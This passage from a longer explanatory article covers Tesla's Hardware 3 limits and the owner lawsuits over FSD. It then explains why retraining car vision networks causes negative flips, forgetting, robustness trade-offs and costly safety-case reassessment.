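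Tesla's statements about those cars changed gradually. Early on, its chief executive, Elon Musk, gave an assurance that Tesla would take care of Hardware 3 owners who had bought FSD, according to Teslarati's *Tesla to upgrade HW3 cars to Hardware 4*. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla would have to replace their computers, which would be "painful and difficult". On a call in October 2025 the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said "we have not completely given up on HW3", Quartz reports. Tesla announced v14 Lite, a reduced version of its software for these cars, on the same call, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms FSD 14 ‘Lite’ for Older HW3 Cars Coming in 2026* (2025).

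On 22 April 2026 Musk told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". He called memory bandwidth "the choke point" and said Hardware 3 had one eighth as much as Hardware 4, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability; Plans Hardware Upgrades and “Micro-Factories”* (2026).

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Elon Musk said the gap "was only supposed to be a 3x difference", according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026). He blamed a hardware bug in a part of the chip's design that Tesla had licensed from another company. UA.News' *Гендиректор Tesla Илон Маск признал дефект чипа примерно в 4 млн авто*, which summarises a report by the car news site Electrek, notes that Musk did not name that company or say when Tesla found the bug.

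The same summary gives a bandwidth of 68 GB/s for each Hardware 3 chip, as Tesla stated in 2019, and 224 GB/s for Hardware 4. Electrek estimates that Hardware 3 really achieves one eighth of the Hardware 4 figure, or 28 GB/s. The table applies these figures to the example above, on the generous assumption that the chip uses all its bandwidth to read weights.

| Chip | Bandwidth | Largest network at 30 runs a second | Runs per second of a 2 GB network |
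|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3, as stated in 2019 | 68 GB/s | 2.3 GB | 34 |
| Hardware 3, as estimated in 2026 | 28 GB/s | 0.9 GB | 14 |
| Hardware 4 | 224 GB/s | 7.5 GB | 112 |

At the stated bandwidth, Hardware 3 could only just run the 2 GB network at the full rate. At the estimated bandwidth, it would miss more than half the images. Switching to 4-bit weights would shrink the network to 1 GB, which is still slightly too large to run at the full rate at the estimated bandwidth.

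Musk's explanation is plausible, but the figure of one eighth the bandwidth is his own, and Electrek's estimate depends on it. Eight times the bandwidth may also not be enough for unsupervised driving. Tesla began rolling out version 15 of FSD on 21 November 2026, and it still requires constant supervision on customers' Hardware 4 cars, according to UA.News' *Musk backs discount for Tesla owners transferring driver-assistance package*. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, expects unsupervised driving in customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027.

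### The reduced software and the promised retrofit

Tesla started releasing v14 Lite to a limited group of Hardware 3 owners in late June 2026. In April, Elluswamy had called it a "distilled version" of the Hardware 4 software that would have basically all the same features. Notebookcheck's *Tesla releases FSD 14 Lite to HW3 Model Y* lists what v14 Lite added, including parking, reversing, a choice of where to park on arrival, and fewer needless slowdowns. Notebookcheck describes it as less capable than the version on newer cars and unable to run unsupervised. Notebookcheck attributes these limits to too little memory, whereas Musk blamed slow memory access. A smaller network helps with both problems. The release notes give no error rates, so they do not show how much accuracy Tesla gave up.

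Tesla released the full version 14 in October 2025 for its newest hardware only, so owners of older cars waited more than eight months for their version. Less than five months later, Tesla began releasing version 15 to Hardware 4 cars. So even when a carmaker designs its own chips and trains its own networks, its older cars can receive major changes late and in reduced form.

In April Musk also offered owners who had bought FSD either a discount on a new car with Hardware 4 or a retrofit of their current car, which would include a new computer and new cameras. He said service centres would be too slow, so Tesla would have to set up "micro factories" in large cities. Stumpf points out in *Tesla Says It Will Need To Build Micro Factories* that the offer left out subscribers and people who had bought a car intending to subscribe later. Musk did say that converting all Hardware 3 cars would make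 sense over time.

Replacing the computer and cameras is difficult partly because there are so many cars. If each replacement took a mechanic four hours, 4 million cars would need 16 million hours, or a year's work for about 9,000 people. The offer covers far fewer cars, since Tesla counted about 1.7 million paying FSD customers in late 2026, including subscribers and all generations of hardware.

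Tesla has since said little about the retrofit. Electrek (2026) found no update on the micro-factories or any other plan in the July earnings call. According to UA.News' *Tesla did not answer shareholders about possible free HW3 upgrade* (2026), Musk suggested on that call that an upgrade might make sense at some point, perhaps straight to a later computer.

Before Tesla's October earnings call, shareholders submitted and ranked questions online. The fifth-ranked question, with 557 votes representing 652,900 shares, asked when owners would learn whether they could upgrade their hardware for free. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla answered nine questions, including some that ranked lower, but skipped this one. No analyst raised the subject.

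At the December meeting, a shareholder asked whether Hardware 3 owners could transfer their FSD purchase to a new Hardware 4 car and get a discount for having waited. Musk said yes, but gave no amount, start date or conditions. Tesla had allowed such transfers several times since 2023 and ended them in early 2026. A transfer helps owners who are ready to buy another Tesla, but it does not upgrade the computer in the old car.

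### What owners allege

Tesla now accepts that Hardware 3 cannot support unsupervised driving. The lawsuits concern what Tesla told buyers, whether they relied on it and what Tesla owes them.

The case that has gone furthest is Thomas LoSavio's. LoSavio, a retired attorney, bought a Model S in 2017 and paid $8,000 for the self-driving software. His car later received a free upgrade to Hardware 3, which is now outdated too. He alleges that Tesla misled buyers about what their cars could do and wants refunds for people who paid extra for the software between 2016 and 2024. The claims include fraud, negligence and breaches of California's consumer and advertising laws, according to the district court's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025). Tesla denies the claims.

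That order let LoSavio sue on behalf of other buyers in California, about 3,000 people by Mint's account. Many more owners were excluded from the group because they had signed agreements to settle disputes by arbitration. On 16 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the order. Chiem (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* that the court held there was no proof that all members of the group had seen the disputed statement on Tesla's website. The statement was on a page about Tesla's Autopilot system, and customers could complete a purchase without opening that page.

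The ruling did not address whether the statement was true. Ehsan (2026), in *Tesla Just Won in Court*, explains that the case continues before the district judge, that individual buyers can still sue, and that LoSavio's lawyers can propose a narrower group of people who saw the page. But few owners would sue alone over a software package, because the legal costs would exceed the refund. The ruling sets no binding precedent for other cases.

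One of those is *Waller v. Tesla*, filed in June 2026 on behalf of buyers of FSD on all hardware up to the third generation. The plaintiffs allege that Tesla committed fraud by withholding information. Owners have also brought group actions in China and Australia. In Europe, a campaign that began in the Netherlands reported in November 8,668 confirmed registrations from 42 countries.

Mischa Sigtermans paid €6,400 for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in 2019 and still cannot use it, because the Dutch approval of April 2026 covers only the latest hardware. Documents from the Dutch vehicle authority indicate that Tesla submitted only Hardware 4 for approval, according to UA.News's summary of Electrek's reporting, so the authority did not necessarily judge the older computer unsafe.

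### Cameras, suppliers and mobile networks

Tesla's retrofit includes cameras because a better computer cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. Hardware 3 cameras record about 1.2 million pixels per image, while Hardware 4 cameras record about 5 million. The 60-centimetre sign in the first section was about 20 pixels wide at 60 metres in an image 1,920 pixels wide. In an image 1,280 pixels wide with the same field of view, the sign would be about 13 pixels wide at that distance and would not reach 20 pixels until the car was 40 metres away. At 80 km/h, the car would reach that point 0.9 seconds later.

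Old cameras also complicate retraining. Their images may differ from those of new cameras in colour and contrast, and the cameras may be mounted in different positions, so a network trained on images from new cars can make more errors on images from old cars. The maker then has to keep collecting and labelling images from the old cameras, although fewer of them remain in use each year.

A supplier can stop developing a camera even when its hardware has spare capacity. The carmaker usually lacks the training data and source code to continue alone. After Tesla split from Mobileye in 2016, for example, the Mobileye cameras in Tesla's Hardware 1 cars still depended on its former partner. A later section covers how long makers are legally required to keep supplying fixes.

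Old hardware can also lose its mobile connection. Mobile operators close old networks to reuse their frequencies, and a modem built only for 2G or 3G cannot connect to 4G or 5G. In February 2022 the American operator AT&T shut down its 3G network. Tesla had fitted 3G modems to the Model S until about the middle of 2015, so the newest of these cars lost their mobile connection before they were seven years old. Tesla offered owners a replacement modem for about $200. Cars without the replacement could still download updates over Wi-Fi if they were parked within range of a network and the owner connected them.

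## Why is retraining a model unlike fixing a bug?

A programmer who fixes a bug changes particular lines of code and can trace which other parts of the program depend on them. Retraining changes a network's weights, and the network uses almost all of its weights for every image. Retraining can therefore change how the network classifies any image, including those it previously classified correctly.

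Ordinary software discards speed-limit signs that apply to an exit lane. If one line of its code compares the sign's position with the wrong lane marking, a programmer corrects that line. That line never runs on images without an exit sign, so the car treats them exactly as before. A code fix can also cause new faults, but the programmer knows where to look for them.

Suppose the network reads a blurred 80 sign as 50, with scores of 4.0 for "50" and 3.8 for "80". A value inside the network, a, measures how much the first digit looks like an 8, and the score for "80" includes the term 2.0 × a. For the blurred sign a is 1.0, so raising the weight from 2.0 to 2.5 lifts the score for "80" to 4.3 and corrects the error. But the network had correctly read a dirty 50 sign, with scores of 3.0 for "50" and 2.7 for "80". For that sign a is 0.8, so the new weight raises the score for "80" to 3.1, and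 the network now reads the sign as 80. Training adjusts millions of weights at once, and nobody can tell by reading them which images the network will read differently.

Retraining a model changes some of its answers even when the training images stay the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, a public collection of images in 1,000 classes, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy does better on half of those images, replacing one copy with the other makes the answer worse for 5.2% of the test images and leaves the accuracy unchanged.

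### Counting the errors that an update adds

A negative flip is an image that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such images in a test collection of N images:

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[old model right on xᵢ and new model wrong on xᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For example, a sign-recognition network with 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images makes 500 errors. A retrained network might correct 300 of them and make 200 new ones.

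| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 |

Accuracy rises to 96% and the negative flip rate is 2%, so half of the new network's 400 errors are on images that the old one read correctly.

The change in accuracy equals the share of corrected images minus the share of negative flips, here 3% − 2% = 1%. An update that corrected 100 errors and added none would raise accuracy by the same amount. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example in which two updates have the same net effect on ten samples, but one causes one negative flip and the other three.

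Yan and colleagues also compare the number of flips with the number expected by chance. If the new network's errors were unrelated to the old one's, there would be 380 flips, which is 4% of the 9,500 images that the old network read correctly. The actual 200 flips are about 53% of the number expected by chance.

New errors can do more harm than old ones, because people adapt to the old ones. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who are used to a diagnostic model and still rely on that experience after an update. Similarly, a driver may know that the car misreads a certain sign on the way to work but trust it to read the others.

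### Training a model to keep its correct answers

Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips by adding a term to the training loss. They call their approach positive-congruent training, and its most effective version is focal distillation:

total loss = ordinary loss + Σ (α + β · 1[old model right on xᵢ]) · D(new scores, old scores)

D measures how far the new model's scores are from the old model's. The factor α applies to every image, and β adds weight to the images that the old model classified correctly. Training therefore pushes the new model to match the old one more strongly where the old one was right than where it was wrong.

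In a test with two training runs of the same network design, the method cut negative flips on ImageNet from 6.44% to 2.35%. The error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% without the extra term to 30.47% with it. Giving more weight to the images that the old model had right worked much less well, and on a second image collection, of plants and animals, it raised the flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07%.

Averaging the outputs of many separately trained networks reduced flips further, to 1.70%. But this required 187 million weights instead of 12 million, too many to fit easily on a camera's chip.

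Adding new classes makes the problem harder. When Madala and Do's engineers teach a network one new road sign, the network can mistake old signs for the new one if their images lie near the boundary between the classes. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) tested this case on ImageNet in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. They trained an old model on some of the classes and a new one on all of them, then counted flips on the old classes. Without countermeasures, 9.15% of the images flipped. Focal distillation reduced this to 7.55%.

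Their own method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes during training, so the old classes have to outscore them by a wider margin. That margin remains when the engineers remove the bonus after training. With the bonus alone, the model would learn the new classes poorly, so it also learns from the old model and from one that the researchers trained on all classes in the normal way. One version reduced flips to 6.09% of images without raising the overall error rate.

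### Adversarial training and what it costs

To make a network resist attack, engineers mostly use adversarial training, which *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) still describes as the most effective defence. It replaces each training image with a version that an attacker might produce:

w* = the w that minimises Σ max over δ of loss(f(xᵢ + δ; w), yᵢ), with δ no larger than ε

For each image, a program searches for the change δ within the limit ε that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, and repeats the process many times. A ten-step search adds about ten times the computing of an ordinary training step. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of three object detectors, producing the altered images took more than 85% of the time for each batch, and up to 99%. At 85%, a batch takes almost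 seven times as long as the rest of the work alone.

Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports this loss in all the earlier adversarial training schemes for object detectors that it reviews. One detector, RobustDet, did better on both unaltered and altered images by using different weights for each, but it did not eliminate the loss. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, reports the same trade-off and treats it as inherent in adversarial training.

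Newer work suggests that models can gain some extra robustness with little loss of ordinary accuracy. *TASER* (2026) adds a term that smooths the network's response to small changes in the image. Across five forms of adversarial training, it raised the robustness score by an average of 6.32 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.49 points, a loss small enough to be due to chance. Training took 1.17 to 1.27 times as long. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) also reports a better balance between robustness and accuracy than earlier methods, in tests that include CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Both results concern classifiers, and TASER's gain comes on top of adversarial training, so the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself is not recovered.

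A network may also learn to resist only the attack used in training. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training of detectors usually depends on one attack goal, one limit ε and one loss, so the protection may not extend to other attacks. For example, a detector trained against faint noise across the whole image may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker on a sign.

Some defences avoid adversarial training but need more computing in the car. *AdROD* (2026) describes a detector for driving that combines ten networks and is about as accurate on ordinary images as an unprotected one. It takes 13.11 times as much computing to run, and it processed 5.4 images a second on an Nvidia computer designed for robots and vehicles. At that rate, a car going 80 km/h travels about 4 metres between images. A car whose chip is already at its limit could not run such a defence.

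### Robustness can get worse in the same way

A maker might expect a network that is more robust on average to resist everything its predecessor resisted. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, showed that this is not so. They define a robustness negative flip as an image on which no attack within a set limit fools the old model, while at least one fools the new model:

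RNF = (1/m) Σ 1[old model right on x′ⱼ and new model wrong on x″ⱼ]

Here m is the number of test images, x′ⱼ is the strongest altered version of image j that the attack program finds against the old model, and x″ⱼ is the strongest one it finds against the new model. The program runs a new search for each model. A search can miss an attack, so measured robustness depends on how well the program searches.

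The researchers attacked seven published classifiers that were built to resist attack. The classifiers were for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference people barely notice. The attack program had full access to each model and took 50 steps per image. Under attack, the least robust model misclassified 44.15% of 2,000 test images and the most robust misclassified 36.70%, including images they would have got wrong without an attack.

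Angioni and colleagues then compared the models in pairs, as if a maker were replacing one with the other. Even when the new model was more robust overall, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips, meaning that attacks fooled the new model but not the old one. In the worst case, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. Across the 2,000 images, the new model corrected 144 of the old model's errors under attack but made 126 new ones, affecting 6.3% of the images.

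To reduce such flips, the researchers extended focal distillation to images under attack. Their method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, starts from the new robust model and adjusts its weights to minimise

Σ max over x′ of { γ · loss(yᵢ, f(x′)) + α · D(f(x′), f_new(x′)) + β · 1[old model right on x′] · D(f(x′), f_old(x′)) }

The maximum means that a program first searches for the altered image x′ that makes the whole expression largest. The γ term is the ordinary loss, which trains the model to predict the correct label yᵢ even under attack. The α term keeps the scores close to the new model's scores from before this extra training, to preserve the improvements that justified the update. The β term pulls the scores towards the old model's, but only on altered images that the old model still classified correctly.

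The three factors add up to 1, and the researchers set γ to 0.05 or 0.1, so most of the training signal came from the two existing models. They used a quick one-step attack during training and made 12 passes through 40,000 images.

They tested the method on ten pairs in which the new model was better both on ordinary images and under attack. The researchers had left out four other pairs with few robustness negative flips, so the remaining ten were difficult ones. The table gives averages calculated from their results for each pair.

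| Way of updating | Error, ordinary images | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the new model unchanged | 12.06% | 2.87% | 39.19% | 4.93% |
| Positive-congruent training | 7.44% | 1.28% | 54.33% | 15.97% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 9.47% | 1.74% | 43.56% | 7.08% |
| Robustness-congruent adversarial training | 10.44% | 1.87% | 39.48% | 4.75% |

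Positive-congruent training cut negative flips by more than half, as intended. But because it trained only on unaltered images, it also removed much of the models' resistance to attack. In one pair, the error on ordinary images fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, while the error under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. A maker that tested only ordinary images would have missed this loss of resistance.

The new method avoided that damage and removed about a third of the ordinary negative flips. It reduced robustness negative flips by an average of only 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four of the 2,000 images, and in three of the ten pairs it produced more of them than installing the new model unchanged. Angioni and colleagues also prove that adding a penalty for flips does not slow learning in the long run, so four times as much training data still halves the remaining gap to the best possible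 model. The proof does not show that this best model has no flips, and the researchers acknowledge that their method only reduces the problem.

### From small photographs to detectors in cars

These percentages don't apply to cars because the tasks differ, even though a CIFAR-10 photograph is as large as the image of the 60-centimetre speed-limit sign at about 38 metres. The classifier receives one picture with one object in the middle. A car's detector must also find the object and can miss it altogether. It also receives dozens of successive images of the object, so an error on one of them may not change what the dashboard shows.

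The attack in the experiment also differs from a sticker attack. The program had access to all the network's weights and changed every pixel slightly. A sticker changes a small area strongly and has to work from many distances, usually against a network whose weights the attacker does not know. Angioni and colleagues tested only image classifiers, although they expect similar flips in other fields, such as malware detection.

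The cause of the flips is general, however. Any two differently trained networks have slightly different boundaries between classes, so some images will be well inside the boundary for one network and close to it for the other. Detectors in cars are probably affected too, but nobody can infer from CIFAR-10 how often their outputs flip.

Robustness negative flips also concern an attacker who designs a new attack for each model, so they don't show whether a sticker designed against the old network still fools the new one. An update could stop that sticker from working but make the same sign easier to attack with a different one.

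### Forgetting what the new images leave out

Engineers usually retrain a network by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new images instead of starting from random weights. If the new images contain few of the old objects, the network can forget those objects, because nothing in the loss preserves what it had learned about them. Forgetting is a fall in average performance on earlier tasks, so a network can show no forgetting and still have negative flips, which are inputs that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

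In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in four object detectors. They fine-tuned broadly trained networks on small specialised collections, such as tabletop-22 and cardd-22, each with 247 images and 22 classes. They then tested the detectors on 21,861 objects from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The original networks could recognise these kinds of object, but the new class lists did not include them.

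The test ignored names and checked only whether one of the detector's 300 best boxes still covered the object. A box counted if the area it shared with the correct box was at least half the area the two covered together.

| Detector | Before | After tabletop-22 | After cardd-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.1% | 85.1% | 78.7% |
| OWLv2 | 98.0% | 78.0% | not tested |
| RF-DETR | 98.5% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
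| YOLOX | 92.1% | 82.3% | 74.1% |

OWLv2's average precision rose from 63.8% to 79.8% on the new classes but fell from 55.6% to 7.2% on other objects, so tests on the new classes alone did not reveal the decline. Its ability to identify the other objects it found suffered most. For a car, missing an object can be worse than failing to identify it, because the driving software can brake for an unidentified obstacle but not for one that the detector never reports.

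Much of the loss came from how the model ranked its boxes. YOLOX produces 8,400 candidate boxes per image, and after fine-tuning it still placed boxes on most of the objects but ranked them too low to make the top 300. When Bui and colleagues counted all the candidates, the loss on tabletop-22 shrank from 10.5 points to 0.8. When they required a tighter fit between the boxes, more of the loss came from boxes that had moved.

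They also found a cheap remedy, which is to average the old and new networks:

w = 0.75 · w_new + 0.25 · w_old

The average must include the stored statistics that the network uses to rescale values between its layers. Averaging needs no further training. It improved coverage in every combination tested and lowered accuracy on the new classes by at most 2.47 points.

Fine-tuning on so few images is an extreme case, and a model should forget less if the carmaker mixes old images into the new training set. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) reports that the detector YOLOv8 kept almost all of its performance on COCO after learning to recognise fruit, even without special precautions against forgetting. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) found a lot of forgetting in the part of the detector that labels boxes, but very little in the part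 that proposes them.

Bui and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the second result to the images. In the experiment behind the second result, only the list of classes changed between training stages, while in their own experiment the kind of scene changed too. A carmaker adding one sign to a collection of images of familiar streets is closer to the case where only the classes changed, and a carmaker adapting a network to another country is closer to the case where both changed.

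### Smaller changes than full retraining

Retraining can disturb the whole model, so an alternative is to change as little of it as possible. *Arachne* (2019), an early attempt at this, picks out the weights that seem responsible for an error and searches for better values for them, leaving the others unchanged.

Fujitsu tried a similar method on a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team looked for weights that strongly influenced the misclassified images but had little influence on the correct ones. In the settings they describe, they selected between 16 and 309. A search program then tried many sets of values for these weights, adding points for each corrected image and subtracting more for each new error.

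For partly hidden cars, the repair kept overall accuracy from falling but still caused some negative flips. For pictures of fronts and backs, the researchers found settings that caused no negative flips in the test images, but these corrected very few errors. When they required no negative flips in either the training or the test images, the repair often corrected only one error or none. They tried 66 combinations of settings, ten times each, and still could not guarantee anything about images outside their collection.

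Larger networks are harder to repair this way. A study by You and colleagues compared 16 repair methods under the same conditions. Arachne corrected 12.7% of the errors made by an 8-layer network for handwritten digits, but only 0.34% of those made by a 249-layer network for ImageNet. On average, methods that change individual neurons lowered accuracy by about 1%, while methods that retrain the whole network raised it by 0.17%. No method was best at correcting errors while also preserving robustness, fairness and earlier correct answers.

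*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) explains why changing only a few weights does not limit how many of the network's answers change, as the single weight in the example of the two signs showed. The paper's method, REASSURE, leaves the original network as it is and adds a small corrective network. This is possible because many networks divide all possible images into regions and apply a simple linear formula within each. REASSURE adds a correction in the region that contains the faulty image and uses a second small network to switch the correction off elsewhere.

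This method is closer to a code patch than any other here, but its narrow reach is also a weakness. Two photographs of the same sign from slightly different distances can fall into different regions, so a correction for one may not help with the other. The method also needs at least three consecutive layers of a type that many image networks lack. You and colleagues could not use it on two of their five test collections.

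Another option is to keep the original weights fixed and train small sets of new ones throughout the network, as the common technique LoRA does. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) tried LoRA on large driving models that combine images with language and found that they still adapted poorly to driving scenes. The paper instead proposes adding several modules and having the system choose among them based on visibility, traffic and the question it has to answer. The researchers report less forgetting, but the models they tested are far larger than the networks in most cars on the road.

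When the radio link is the bottleneck, a maker can retrain on its servers and send only some of the weights. *Deep Partial Updating* (2020) proposes this for small devices that cannot retrain themselves. The server trains the whole network, then keeps the changes that contribute most to lowering the loss. *Enabling Deep Learning on Edge Devices* (2022) explains that the server judges each weight's contribution by how far the weight moved and how strongly the loss depended on it. The server then resets the other weights to their old values and trains the selected ones a little more.

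For a network of 20 million one-byte weights, a complete update takes 20 megabytes. If only 5% of the weights change, the new values take 1 megabyte and a map of their positions takes another 2.5. The rule for selecting those weights limits how much more average loss a partial update can have than a full one, but it doesn't limit negative flips, the cases that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. The manufacturer therefore still has to test the result as a new network.

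## How much testing must be repeated after a model changes?

When a model's weights change, its old test results are out of date because they came from a network the car no longer runs. Other work can still be valid, such as the labels on old images or the analysis of what the car has to detect. Engineers work out what is still valid by reviewing the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

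A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "the car stops at stop signs", into narrower claims until a test report or calculation can support each one. It also lists assumptions, for example that the car has a certain camera and drives on British roads. If an assumption is false, the argument fails even if the network has not changed.

### AMLAS and the stop-sign detector

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for building a safety case for a trained network. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), applies the method's six stages to an object detector that must find stop signs for a self-driving car in the United Kingdom.

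The engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful human driver. They then work out what the detector must achieve, given the car's speed, its brakes and the number of images the car takes of each sign. In the example, the detector must find a sign on the car's path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of the sign and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. The chance of reporting a sign that isn't there must be below 1% per image.

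In the second stage, engineers turn these requirements into a score that a test program can compute, here an average precision of at least 0.90. The detector has to reach that score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and sign damage. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations.

The third stage concerns the images, which should cover every combination that can really occur. The example uses images from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that British roads lack. Too few images show heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. They also set aside verification images that the developers never see.

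The developers then train many candidate networks, choose one and record their reasons. A separate verification tests the chosen network on the reserved images, which over-represent hard cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. The program DeepCert can also calculate how much simulated fog can be added before the network misclassifies any of these images. Its proofs hold only for the images tested, and such methods cannot yet handle many of the large networks used in industry. In the last stage, engineers convert the network to run on the car's chip, a step that rounds its weights, and repeat the verification there.

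Paterson and colleagues offer this as an illustration and report no test results for a real detector, so their thresholds are not recommendations. They cite fuller applications, including a safety case by Borg and colleagues for a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

### What new weights put in doubt

Suppose a maker retrains the stop-sign detector on more images, for the same car, camera and roads. The six stages then fare very differently.

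| Stage of AMLAS | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Role of the detector and what the car needs from it | Still valid |
| Measurable requirements | Still valid, unless the update adds a sign or a region |
| Images | Checks on old images still count; new images need their own |
| Training | Needs a new log and a new choice among candidates |
| Verification | All results describe the old weights |
| Integration | Needs a new conversion and new tests on each type of chip |

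The old verification results do not carry over to a new network, even one with a higher average score, because it can misread signs that the old network read correctly (negative flips). Verification images can also become less informative with reuse. If developers add the images that the old network misread to the training set, the new network's score on those images no longer shows how it handles unfamiliar ones. Testing ten candidates on the reserved images and keeping the best has the same effect more slowly, because the best candidate's lead is partly due to luck.

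Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues write in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023) that current practice would require a full assessment and a new safety case after any retraining, because the effects of retraining are so hard to predict.

### How many signs without a miss?

Verification is expensive because rare errors take a lot of testing to rule out. If a network misses each sign with probability p, the chance that it misses none of n independent signs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a given p with 95% confidence if this chance is 5% or less:

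(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a network reads n signs without a miss, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. To show that a network misses fewer than one sign in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 signs without a miss. If the network misses one sign during the test, they need about 474,000, and if it misses two, about 630,000.

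A network that only just meets the target will probably fail this test. With a true miss rate of one in 100,000, it has a 5% chance of processing 300,000 signs without a miss. Even a network with a true miss rate of one in a million has only a 74% chance.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a limit. By the same rule, a maker would need 3 million kilometres without an event, which would take 1,000 cars 75 days at 40 kilometres a day each. If the maker counted only kilometres driven with the current weights, it would have to start again from zero after each update.

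### Why 300,000 images are not 300,000 trials

The rule assumes independent trials, but successive camera images are far from independent. If a branch hides a sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. A car travelling at 80 km/h covers the last 80 metres before a sign in 3.6 seconds and takes 108 images at 30 a second. At 108 images per sign, 300,000 images show only about 2,800 signs, and detecting all 2,800 rules out only miss rates above roughly one in 900.

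Correlation also affects the requirement to find a sign in 95% of images. One detector might miss each sign in 5 of every 100 images, which would hardly matter because it finds the sign in the other 95. Another might find 95 of 100 signs in every image of them but never find the other five. Both average 95% over all images, but a car using the second would miss five signs entirely.

Counting signs instead of images removes only part of the problem, because test cars pass the same signs repeatedly. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for such groups:

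effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of passes per sign and ρ is the correlation between the results of two passes. If cars pass each sign 100 times and ρ is 0.1, then 300,000 passes are equivalent to about 27,500 independent ones, and the maker needs about 3.3 million passes to reach its target. Signs in the same town or weather are correlated too. Statisticians have developed tests for such cases. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating performance by situation, cites a design by Berk and colleagues for vehicle sensors with dependent failures.

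The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If all the driving took place in summer, it does not cover driving in snow. It does not cover physical attacks either, because an attacker chooses a sticker that works rather than one at random. Testing resistance to attack requires a new search for attacks against the new weights.

### York's proposal for smaller retests

Picardi and colleagues consider a full reassessment disproportionate for small changes. They propose transfer assurance, in which engineers keep the parts of the safety case that a change leaves intact and reassess the rest.

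Before the car goes on sale, engineers go through the safety case and build monitors for assumptions that could fail in service. A moisture sensor, for instance, could pick up fog too thick for the detector. A monitor using satellite positioning could flag a reading of a 30 mph sign on a British motorway, where such signs are unlikely.

When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the network, engineers judge which claims the change affects. Picardi and colleagues expect people, not software, to make this judgement. Instead of retraining the network, the engineers may restrict the function, for example by switching it off in thick fog.

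If engineers do retrain a model, they plan the training to limit reassessment. In transfer learning, they hold many of the network's layers fixed, or "frozen", and train only the others. To add a new subtype of sign, for example, they might collect a small set of images and relabel some old ones. They would have to justify the new images and labels, but might not need to repeat the assurance work on historic data or the frozen layers.

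Reusing data checks is easier to justify than reusing test results. If engineers freeze the first 15 of 20 layers, those layers produce the same numbers as before for every old image, but the five retrained layers can turn those numbers into a different answer. The maker would therefore still have to run the whole network on all the verification images. That takes little human work once the images are labelled, so most of the saving would come from collecting, labelling and documenting less.

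Nobody has yet shown how large the saving is. Picardi and colleagues report no experiment and state that they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing a network trained in steps. They also have no guidance on when to collect more data, split a class into finer ones or restrict the function. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still listed continuous assurance over a system's life as future work. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes AMLAS as focused mainly on the design phase.

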